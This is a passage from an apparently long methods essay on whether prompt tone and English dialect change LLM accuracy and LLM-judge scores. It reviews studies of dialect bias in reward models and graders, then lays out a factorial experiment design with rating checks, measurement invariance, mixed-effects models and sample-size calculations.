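A negative *A* means the judge has moved closer to the humans, so agreement should rise. If Δ is 0.54 and the tone lowers scores by 0.10, *A* is −0.10. But if the human markers were more generous, Δ might be −0.05. The same drop would then give *A* = 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10, and agreement should fall.

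The prediction held up fairly well. For the seven models not designed to reason at length, *A* and the change in agreement correlated at −0.68 (*p* = 0.019), even when the researchers calculated them from different queries. Tone had little effect on the quality of the search rankings. Some passages changed places, but NDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality, changed by at most 0.011.

The researchers acknowledge that the rude wrappers also changed the instructions about how much to explain. "Don't waste my time with explanations" is both an insult and a request for brevity, so the effect can't be credited to rudeness alone. But the request for brevity probably isn't the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also became stricter with the deferential wrappers.

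The study suggests that changes in strictness could explain why rudeness helped in some earlier experiments and did harm in others. This seems doubtful for experiments with exam questions, because a model choosing between A, B, C and D isn't being strict or lenient, and the correct answer is fixed. The explanation is more plausible when a model gives ratings.

### Do scorers favour Standard English?

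Developers train chatbots using scorers called reward models, which learn from human preferences to predict which of two answers people would choose. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers in Standard English and in machine-made African American English. The conversion applied ten grammatical rules, then changed some spellings to imitate pronunciation. All 17 models were worse at picking the better answer in the converted text, by an average of 4 points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them.

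Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the same answer in each dialect. With the machine-made text, all 17 models scored Standard English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But with 2,365 human-written pairs, six models scored Standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference.

The models scored the human-written texts, mostly tweets, without a prompt, which made them a less natural test of a reward model. But speakers in an earlier study had rated text from the spelling tool only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so awkward text may explain some of the strong preference. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that all 17 models preferred a Standard English answer even when the prompt was in African American English.

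In a newer study, *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used questions written by speakers. The questions came from ReDial, Lin and colleagues' parallel set in Standard English and African American English, and Yang attached the same correct answer to both versions of each. Eight of ten reward models gave the answer significantly different scores depending on the question's dialect, though the differences were small. The answer scored higher after Standard English for algorithm questions, but slightly higher after African American English for logic and planning. When a judge receives the prompt, the prompt's dialect can therefore change the score.

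The evidence of a dialect penalty in mathematics is weak. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, collected 394 answers by American school students, each with at least one grammatical feature of African American English. They made a second version of each answer with that feature standardised, and GPT-4o marked both from 0 to 4. The original answers scored 0.02 points lower on average, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.713). The 95% confidence interval makes a penalty of more than 0.13 points unlikely.

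That interval applies only to the effect of changing one feature. Many of the standardised answers still had other dialect features, as well as typing errors. At least one edit also reversed the meaning. A student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$", and the standardised version says that anyone can pay more than that.

Siedahmed and colleagues then told GPT-4o not to mark students down for their dialect. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and by 0.26 for the standardised ones. But the new prompt also made full marks easier to get, by dropping the requirement that work be correct "with complete explanation or justification". That change could account for most of the rise, especially since the standardised answers gained nearly as much, so the rise may not be evidence of a hidden dialect penalty.

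Style seems to affect essay scores more than mathematics scores. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) rewrote model answers with grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing, and told two models to ignore style when marking them. Llama 3.3 70B deducted 1.9 points out of 10 for informal language in essays and 1.35 for non-native phrasing, while Qwen 2.5 72B deducted 1.2 and 0.9. Mathematics and programming answers lost little or nothing. The researchers meant the rewrites to keep the same content, but they don't report having people mark the rewritten essays, and some may have become less precise.

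In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026), an expert marked content and language separately for 116 physics explanations by German students. All eleven automatic scorers were more likely to underrate a student's understanding when the language was weaker, although the link wasn't significant for every scorer. A scorer can largely ignore how a student writes when the answer is a number or a letter, but in an explanation the wording is also the evidence of understanding.

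### How a judge can add a dialect penalty to a tone effect

The multiple-choice tone experiments are largely safe from dialect bias in scoring because the scored answer is just a letter. Studies that use a model to rate open-ended answers, as FABLE does, are more exposed. Suppose the polite wrappers contain Indian English and the rude ones don't. If the rating model sees the whole prompt and marks Indian English down, polite prompts will score lower even when the answers are identical.

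Hiding the prompt from the judge solves only part of the problem, because the answer may have picked up the prompt's style. If answers to polite prompts contain more dialect features and the judge marks them down for it, politeness will still appear to lower quality.

Showing the judge two answers at once could make the bias worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning. The models rated the African American English tweets as ruder and less articulate than the Standard English ones. The gap generally grew when the models rated both tweets together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was about 52% larger. Crowd workers wrote the Standard English versions and may also have made them tidier or more formal. Even so, an experimenter who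 uses a model to check the politeness of wrappers could mislabel dialect as rudeness.

An experimenter can check whether the prompt affects the judge by having it score the same answers twice, once with the full prompt visible and once with only the plain question. If the tone effect shrinks when the judge sees only the plain question, the judge caused part of it. Hua and colleagues' judge did not see the template, only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. Yang's method instead attaches one fixed answer to every version of the prompt, so any difference in the scores must come from the judge.

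An experimenter can test whether style affects a judge's scores by having it score the same content in two dialects. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) describes a useful minimum standard for automatic measures of translation quality: two dialect versions of a sentence should score as more alike than two versions with different meanings. A judge that fails a test like this is responding more to an answer's form than to its content.

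To check whether the model judge's penalty is justified, speakers of the relevant variety could mark a sample of the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. If the model judge gives lower scores to answers with Indian English features and Indian English speakers don't, the penalty probably comes from the judge. Painter and colleagues kept their human judges blind in this way.

If the speakers also give lower marks, the answers may really be worse, but the speakers may also share the judge's bias. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), human raters and models both rated emails by non-native writers lower than native writers' emails with the same content. It would help to have the markers score correctness separately from style and to give them some answers with identical content in both varieties. A marker who gives those answers different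 scores for correctness has the same bias the experimenter is trying to detect in the model.

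## What would a valid test of prompt wording need?

A valid test would vary both the tone and the variety of English in the same prompts, and have speakers of each variety write and rate them. The nearest published design is in *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI email assistants the same requests in several styles and in machine-generated Indian, Nigerian, Black South African and colloquial Singapore English. With GPT-5.6 Terra, indirect requests, which hint at what the user wants, lowered scores on the paper's three benchmarks by 3.2, 22.4 and 10.7 points. Indian English lowered them by 3.9, 14.7 and 1.9 points, although the last drop was not significant.

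Chen and colleagues never combined changes in dialect and style, so we can't tell from their results whether hinting disadvantages an Indian user more than an American one. Their human check covered a sample of 120 style rewrites but no dialect versions. They did include a useful control: plain rewrites, meant to change the wording and nothing else, made a significant difference in only one of 12 comparisons.

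### Three tones, four Englishes, two registers

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether polite prompts improve accuracy on exam questions, and whether the effect depends on the user's variety of English. The questions stay in Standard English, and only the text around them changes.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Tone | Polite, plain, impatient |
| Variety | American, Indian, Kenyan, Nigerian English |
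| Register | Work message, casual chat |

A factorial design uses every combination of the three tones, four varieties and two registers, which gives 24. Ten speakers of each variety write one wrapper for each of the six combinations of tone and register. They also write a second plain wrapper in each register as the paraphrase control, since even ordinary rewording changes some answers. That makes eight wrappers per writer and 320 in total.

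Each writer should produce all three tones, because if some people wrote the polite wrappers and others wrote the plain ones, differences in education or writing habits could look like effects of tone. For the same reason, each exam question should appear with all eight wrappers written by one writer from each variety.

This design tests only the wording around the questions. Rewriting the questions themselves in Kenyan English would be closer to real use, but it could change the meaning of some of them.

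### Which tones do people use?

Šekrst and Karlić's 2,000 ChatGPT prompts are a better guide to realistic tones than the threats and flattery used in some experiments. Among prompts that asked for something, the share with a politeness marker, such as a greeting, thanks, "please" or "could you", fell from 16.2% in 2023 to 10.9% in 2025. The fall is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

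In 2025, 28% of these requests contained an imperative and 31% were ordinary questions seeking information. None in either year used a performative verb, such as "ask" in "I ask you to translate the song". Meincke and colleagues tested "I order you to answer", which does use one, so it may poorly represent how people give chatbots commands.

Polite and plain wrappers are both realistic. Impatience ("Just answer the question") is a reasonable third tone because it can test claims about rudeness without insults, which are rare. The experiment should also include each question with no wrapper, since many people ask questions that way.

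These prompts come only from conversations that users chose to share publicly, perhaps because the results were good or funny. ChatGPT's user base also grew substantially between the two years, so the drop in politeness may reflect new users rather than existing users changing their habits. A preliminary sample linked to the r/ChatGPT community, where people discuss prompting techniques, showed the opposite trends.

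The sample is even less informative about particular varieties of English, because Šekrst and Karlić don't break it down by country. If Kenyans wrote 2% of the prompts and used politeness markers three times as often as everyone else, the overall figure would rise by less than half a point. They also kept only English conversations, using language-detection software and then a language model, with a human check. This filtering may have removed prompts that mix English with Nigerian Pidgin or Hindi.

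Chat logs can help an experimenter decide which tones are worth testing. They can't show how an impatient Kenyan would phrase a request.

### Getting speakers to write the prompts

It is better to describe a situation and ask a Kenyan writer what they would type than to ask them to translate "Could you please answer this question?", which would build an American idea of politeness into the Kenyan prompt. Linguists call the first method a written discourse completion task. *Politeness Strategies in Permission-Asking Speech Acts* used one to compare how British people and learners of English ask for permission, taking into account relative power, social distance and how much the request imposes.

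For the work register, the instructions to writers might be: "You are using your company's AI assistant, and your manager can read the conversation. You need the answer to this question. What do you write before it?" For casual chat, the instructions could place the writer at home on a phone. To elicit impatience, they could add that the assistant has been slow all morning.

The last instruction will lead some writers to mention the delay, which is a problem because "You've taken ages, answer this" gives the model information that the plain wrapper lacks. The experimenter should tell writers to express the mood without mentioning its cause, and should return any wrapper that adds a fact or refers to an earlier message.

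A language model could produce the wrappers much faster. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a model wrote Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin versions of 260 sentences, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them for meaning and authenticity. The paper acknowledges that the dialect features reflect what the model has learned about these varieties. Speakers can reject an unnatural sentence, but their review won't reveal the expressions that the model never used.

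The experimenter also needs to confirm which variety each writer speaks. *DialectGen* (2025) matched annotators to dialects with a quiz in which they judged whether ten sentences were acceptable in their own English. However, a Nairobi lawyer who writes nearly standard English might reject many of those sentences and still have Kenyan habits of politeness. A quiz like this should therefore supplement questions about where people grew up and where they use English.

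### What should stay the same?

Different wordings are comparable only if they set the same task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. In this experiment, the line "Reply with one letter" would follow every question. It should not contain "please", because that would make the impatient prompts partly polite.

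Length is harder to match because polite requests often need more words, and cutting every wrapper to eight words would make some unnatural. A sensible compromise is to ask for one-sentence wrappers, record their lengths, and repeat the analysis with only the pairs of similar length. The full analysis estimates the effect of politeness as people express it, while the repeat comes closer to isolating politeness from length. The wrappers in a matched pair may still differ in other ways.

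### Checking meaning, naturalness and politeness

Other speakers of each variety should check the wrappers without knowing the intended tone. They need to judge meaning and naturalness separately, since a sentence can sound natural but express the wrong request.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used a practical version of this check for paraphrases in English, Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers per language each judged 200 paraphrases, including 100 that both judged. They corrected any that had the wrong meaning or sounded unnatural, and if both corrected the same paraphrase, a rule fixed in advance determined which correction to use. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases without changes, but only 71% of the Serbian ones. A language model had written the English paraphrases and translated them into Serbian, so the quality of its English was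 a poor guide to the quality of its Serbian.

Two people can catch most changes of meaning, but politeness needs more raters. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), participants rated emails from 1 to 5 for politeness. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). If we treat 0.43 as the reliability *r* of a single rater, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is

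*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

This gives 0.60 for two raters, 0.84 for seven and 0.94 for twenty. Twenty raters are worth using here because the tones are close together, and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that raters agree least about requests in the middle of the scale.

Each wrapper should therefore get twenty ratings from speakers of its own variety. All four groups should also rate a shared set of 40 wrappers, ten from each variety, so that the experimenter can compare how the groups use the scale. That comes to 8,800 judgements. If each person rated 50 wrappers, as in the email study, the experiment would need 176 raters, 44 from each variety.

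### Do the groups use the scale in the same way?

Testing for measurement invariance requires several questions about the same wrapper, so raters might score how polite, respectful, considerate and pushy it sounds. The score on each question is then modelled as

score = τ + λ × *P* + error

*P* is how polite the rater finds the wrapper overall. The loading λ is how much the score changes when *P* rises by one unit, and it would be negative for "pushy". The intercept τ is the expected score when *P* is zero, and zero is usually set at the average *P*.

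Suppose American raters have a loading of 1 and Kenyan raters have a loading of 0.5, because the Kenyans avoid the ends of the scale. If both groups find one wrapper two units more polite than another, the Americans' scores for the two wrappers will differ by 2 points and the Kenyans' by only 1. If the politer wrapper lowers the model's accuracy by 2 percentage points in both varieties, each additional point of rated politeness will appear to lower accuracy by 1 percentage point in American English and 2 in Kenyan English, only because the two groups use the scale differently.

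To test for this, the experimenter first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, to check that the same four questions measure politeness everywhere. A second version forces the loadings to be equal across groups, and a third also forces the intercepts to be equal. If a restriction makes the model fit clearly worse, that level of invariance fails. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* calls the level with equal loadings metric invariance, and the level with equal intercepts as well scalar invariance. Metric invariance is enough for comparing tone effects.

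*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested invariance for judgements of hate speech and found that it failed across age and personality groups. Politeness is at least as open to interpretation, so invariance may well fail for judgements of politeness too.

Raters from different countries can disagree about a particular word even when the scale works. Kenyan raters might use all four questions just as Americans do and still find "kindly" more polite. The same wrapper would then belong in different tone categories in the two countries.

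The experimenter should keep the raw scores for these tests. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues standardised each rater's scores to the same average and spread, which is sensible when all the raters form one group. Here, standardising would erase much of the evidence about whether the groups use the scale differently.

### What if the scale fails?

A failure of invariance wouldn't necessarily ruin the experiment. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) note in *Measurement Invariance* that strict invariance rarely holds in practice. If only one question, say "pushy", behaves differently, the experimenter can let its loading and intercept vary between groups and use the other questions to link the scales. This is called partial invariance.

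If there are many small differences, approximate invariance works better because it lets the loadings and intercepts vary slightly around a common value. Kelcey, McGinn and Hill (2014), in *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments*, applied a version of this to classroom observers who scored teachers. The observers differed substantially in how they used the scoring criteria, and adjusting for this made the scores better predictors of students' progress.

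Anchoring vignettes seem less promising. Every group rates the same short description, and researchers use the differences between those ratings to adjust the other ratings. This works only if all the groups understand the description the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested the method in eight African and Asian countries and found that this assumption failed between countries. Dialect groups could easily differ in how they understand a description of a "polite request to a colleague".

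A test could also avoid numerical ratings. Trotzke, Balla and colleagues (2025), in *Asking for help*, showed people ten ways of asking for help with a suitcase, such as "Can you help me with this?" and "You will help me with this." Participants chose whether the speaker was addressing a brother, a coworker or a stranger. British, American and German speakers of English grouped the sentences in similar ways. This is encouraging, but the study included only 34 second-language speakers, all Germans tested in Cologne, and social distance is only one part of politeness.

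If none of these methods works, the experimenter can still compare tones within each variety. For example, they can test whether wrappers that Kenyans rate as polite raise or lower accuracy compared with wrappers that Kenyans rate as plain. That result doesn't depend on how Americans use the scale. However, the experimenter couldn't claim that equal steps in politeness have different effects in the two varieties.

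### The statistical model

A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a logistic model is appropriate. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, a version for two tones, two varieties and two registers is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*V* + β₃*R* + β₄*TV* + β₅*TR* + β₆*VR* + β₇*TVR* + *q* + *sT* + *w*

*T* is +½ for polite and −½ for plain, *V* is +½ for Kenyan and −½ for American, and *R* is +½ for a work message and −½ for casual chat. *The syntactic complexity of Russian relative clauses* used the same coding in an experiment on reading. The advantage of this coding is that β₁ is the average effect of tone over both varieties and both registers. If the codes were 0 and 1, β₁ would be the effect of tone in casual American English only.

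| Coefficient | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| β₁ (tone) | Do polite wrappers change accuracy on average? |
| β₂ (variety) | Do Kenyan wrappers change accuracy, whatever their tone? |
| β₃ (register) | Do work-style wrappers change accuracy? |
| β₄ (tone × variety) | Does politeness have a different effect in Kenyan and American English? |
| β₅ (tone × register) | Does politeness have a different effect at work and in casual chat? |
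| β₆ (variety × register) | Does the Kenyan–American gap depend on register? |
| β₇ (all three) | Does the difference in β₄ itself depend on register? |

β₀ is the overall level of accuracy. The full design has more tones and varieties, so most of these terms become sets of coefficients, and there are 24 in all, one for each combination.

The last three terms in the equation are random effects, which treat the questions and wordings as samples from larger populations. *q* allows some questions to be harder than others. *s* allows the effect of tone to vary between questions, which is necessary because "please" and "I order you" have shifted accuracy by about 60 points in opposite directions on different questions. *w* is the effect of a particular wording. A similar term for the writer would be sensible in the full design, since one person's wrappers will resemble each other.

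Without *w* in the model, we could mistake the effect of one odd sentence for an effect of politeness. Estimating *w* requires several wordings for each combination.

Treating questions as a sample also changes what the result means. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the questions that could have been in it. They applied statistical models of this kind to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Advice about writing prompts concerns questions that nobody has tested yet, so it must be based on the second kind of accuracy.

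The coefficients are in log-odds, which can be misleading for interactions. Suppose politeness lowers accuracy from 90% to 88% in American English. The same change in log-odds would lower accuracy in Kenyan English from 80% to about 76.5%. β₄ would then be zero, although politeness lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points in Kenyan English and only 2 in American English. The experimenter should decide in advance which scale matters, and report the predicted accuracies in percentage points either way.

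### How many questions?

In a paired comparison of two tones, let *d* be the share of questions that the model gets right with one tone and wrong with the other, and let δ be the difference in accuracy that the experimenter wants to detect. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the required number of questions that is equivalent to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

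The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. If 10% of questions change outcome and the true effect is 2 percentage points, *n* is 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 1,950.

To find out whether the tone effect differs between two varieties, the experimenter subtracts one estimated effect from the other. If the estimates are independent, their variances add, so the experimenter needs twice as many questions to get the same precision.

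| Aim | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a 2-point tone effect in one variety | 1,950 |
| Detect a 1-point tone effect in one variety | 7,800 |
| Detect a 2-point difference in the tone effect between two varieties | 3,900 per variety |
| The same, after correcting for six such comparisons | 6,000 per variety |

The six comparisons in the last row are between the polite and impatient effects in American English and the same effects in each of the other three varieties. Using the same questions in every variety would reduce these numbers if tone tends to affect the same questions in each.

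All the figures assume that 10% of answers change. In Kumar and Dobariya's July experiment, about 6% of answers changed between the neutral and rude wrappers for one model, and at that rate about 1,200 questions would be enough for the first row. At 20%, the number would be about 3,900. A small pilot can provide a better estimate of the rate.

By the same calculation, with 10% of outcomes changing, the 570 questions in Dobariya and Kumar's larger experiment would give 80% power only for effects of about 3.7 points or more. Smaller effects can still reach significance, but a study will miss them more often, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out. Dobariya and Kumar's first experiment had 50 questions, so only five outcomes would change, too few for a significant result even if all five favoured the same tone.

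Using some common calculators can lead to a sample that is too small. In Kotawala's example, comparing accuracies of 65% and 60% takes 1,028 questions when the correlation between paired outcomes is 0.30. Three widely used formulas and programs return a figure for two separate samples, and a user who then applies the usual correction for pairing gets 515. The programs aren't wrong, but the correction doesn't fit the figure they return.

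The table also leaves out variation between wordings. Messing tested four versions of a prompt on MMLU and found accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. If those differences are real, they imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points between wordings. Comparing one polite wording with one plain wording would then have a standard error of about 1 point from the wordings alone, and adding questions would not reduce it. Using ten wordings of each would cut it to 0.3 points, and the test would need about 2,400 questions instead of 1,950 to compensate for that remaining error.

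Similar questions also reduce precision. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, was too small to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among its ten top-ranked models. The number rose to six after allowing for the similarity of questions within a subject. An experimenter who uses questions from a few subjects should group them by subject in the analysis.

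Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more questions, though they do help when the number of questions is fixed. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But when Messing compared ways to allocate a fixed budget on MMLU, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then wordings.

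Studies of this size are feasible. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs for each feature it tested, and detected effects of 1.5 to 6 points. The full design here would take about 130,000 model calls, because it would ask each of 3,900 questions in 24 combinations, in eight sets of paraphrase controls and once alone. Single-letter answers keep the calls relatively inexpensive, so recruiting the writers and raters would probably be harder than paying for the calls.

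### When can a study claim that tone has no effect?

A study that is too small can miss a real effect of tone, so a non-significant result is not evidence that tone has no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating it as such one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

For an equivalence test, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing, before running the study, the smallest effect that would matter, then testing whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits.

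Suppose the limits are ±2 points and polite prompts score 0.4 points lower than plain ones. With 2,000 questions and 10% of outcomes changing, the interval runs from −1.6 to +0.8, so the experimenter can rule out an effect of 2 points or more. With 250 questions, it runs from −3.7 to +2.9. Neither result is significant in the ordinary test, but only the first supports the claim that the effect is negligible.

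If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with these limits needs about 2,150 questions for 80% power. Showing that the tone effect is practically the same in two varieties needs about 4,300 questions per variety.

The paraphrase control can help set the limits. If two plain wrappers by the same writer typically differ by 1 point, a tone effect of half a point hardly justifies advice about tone. The experimenter should measure that difference in a pilot and fix the limits before seeing the main results.

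### What should the study report?

Readers can check for confounds only if they can see every wrapper. Publication should include:

- all 320 wrappers, the instructions to the writers, and each writer's background
- the individual ratings, with each rater's variety of English
- the exact model version, date, settings and scoring rule
- the number of questions that changed outcome in each direction, for every comparison
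- the tests chosen in advance, separate from any that were added later

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) is a good model for the last item. It examined how chatbots' answers vary with web search and between the app and the API. It reports effects as odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals, corrects the main tests for multiple comparisons, and labels the remaining tests as exploratory.

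The tone experiment should mainly test the effect of tone within each variety and how that effect differs between varieties. If someone later notices that impatient prompts help with chemistry questions in casual Nigerian English, that may be worth a new study, but it shouldn't be presented as the main finding of this one.

### Costs and objections

Suitable writers and raters are scarce. Painter and colleagues had only two annotators for each of their three varieties, and five of the six were men. Finding ten writers and 44 raters from each of four countries would be considerably harder. Using fewer raters makes the politeness scores noisier, but using fewer writers is worse because each one contributes wordings that nobody else would, so two writers can't represent Nigerian English.

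Even ten writers can't fully represent how Nigerians express politeness. A student in Lagos, a civil servant in Abuja and a trader in Kano may be polite in different ways, and paid online participants are likely to be younger and more educated than the population. The random effect for writers captures how much individuals differ, but only among the kinds of people who took part. A careful report would describe "wrappers by university-educated Nigerians" if those were the people recruited.

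People asked to imagine a situation may not write what they would type in real life. They may make their prompts more polite because a researcher will read them, or exaggerate the dialect because they know the study is about dialect. Leaving dialect out of the instructions would help. The experimenter could also ask some participants for real prompts from their chat history and have raters compare these with the prompts written for the study. Using only real prompts would bring back the original problem, since polite and impolite users may also ask different questions.

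The model may also be out of date by the time the study appears. This is a serious problem for any particular score, but much less so for the materials. The wrappers and ratings don't depend on the model, so other researchers can reuse them to test a new one without recruiting anyone. Published questions could end up in training data, so it would be wise to keep some private.

### A cheaper version

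A smaller experiment could use polite and plain wrappers in American and Indian English, in casual chat only. Ten writers from each country would each write one polite wrapper and two plain ones, 60 in all. Twenty raters from each country would check their own country's 30 wrappers. With 2,400 questions, the experiment would take 14,400 calls per model.

The test could detect a 2-point effect of politeness within each variety, under the same assumptions as before. It would have 80% power to detect a difference in that effect between the varieties only if the difference were about 2.8 points or more. A significant effect in American English and a non-significant one in Indian English would not show that the effects differ, so the experimenter would have to test the difference directly.

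Because neither group rates the other's wrappers, the study also couldn't show that the Indian and American wrappers are equally polite. Its conclusions would apply only to the models tested and to casual requests that writers like these put before exam questions.

An even smaller test would be enough to check whether a suspicious word distorted an earlier result. Replacing "kindly" with "please" in a polite wrapper and running both versions on 1,950 questions takes 3,900 calls and no new writers. Spreading the questions over several sentences containing the word would be better, in case one sentence is unusual. The result would show whether that substitution matters for that model, but not how the model treats Indian or Kenyan users, whose prompts differ in more than one word.
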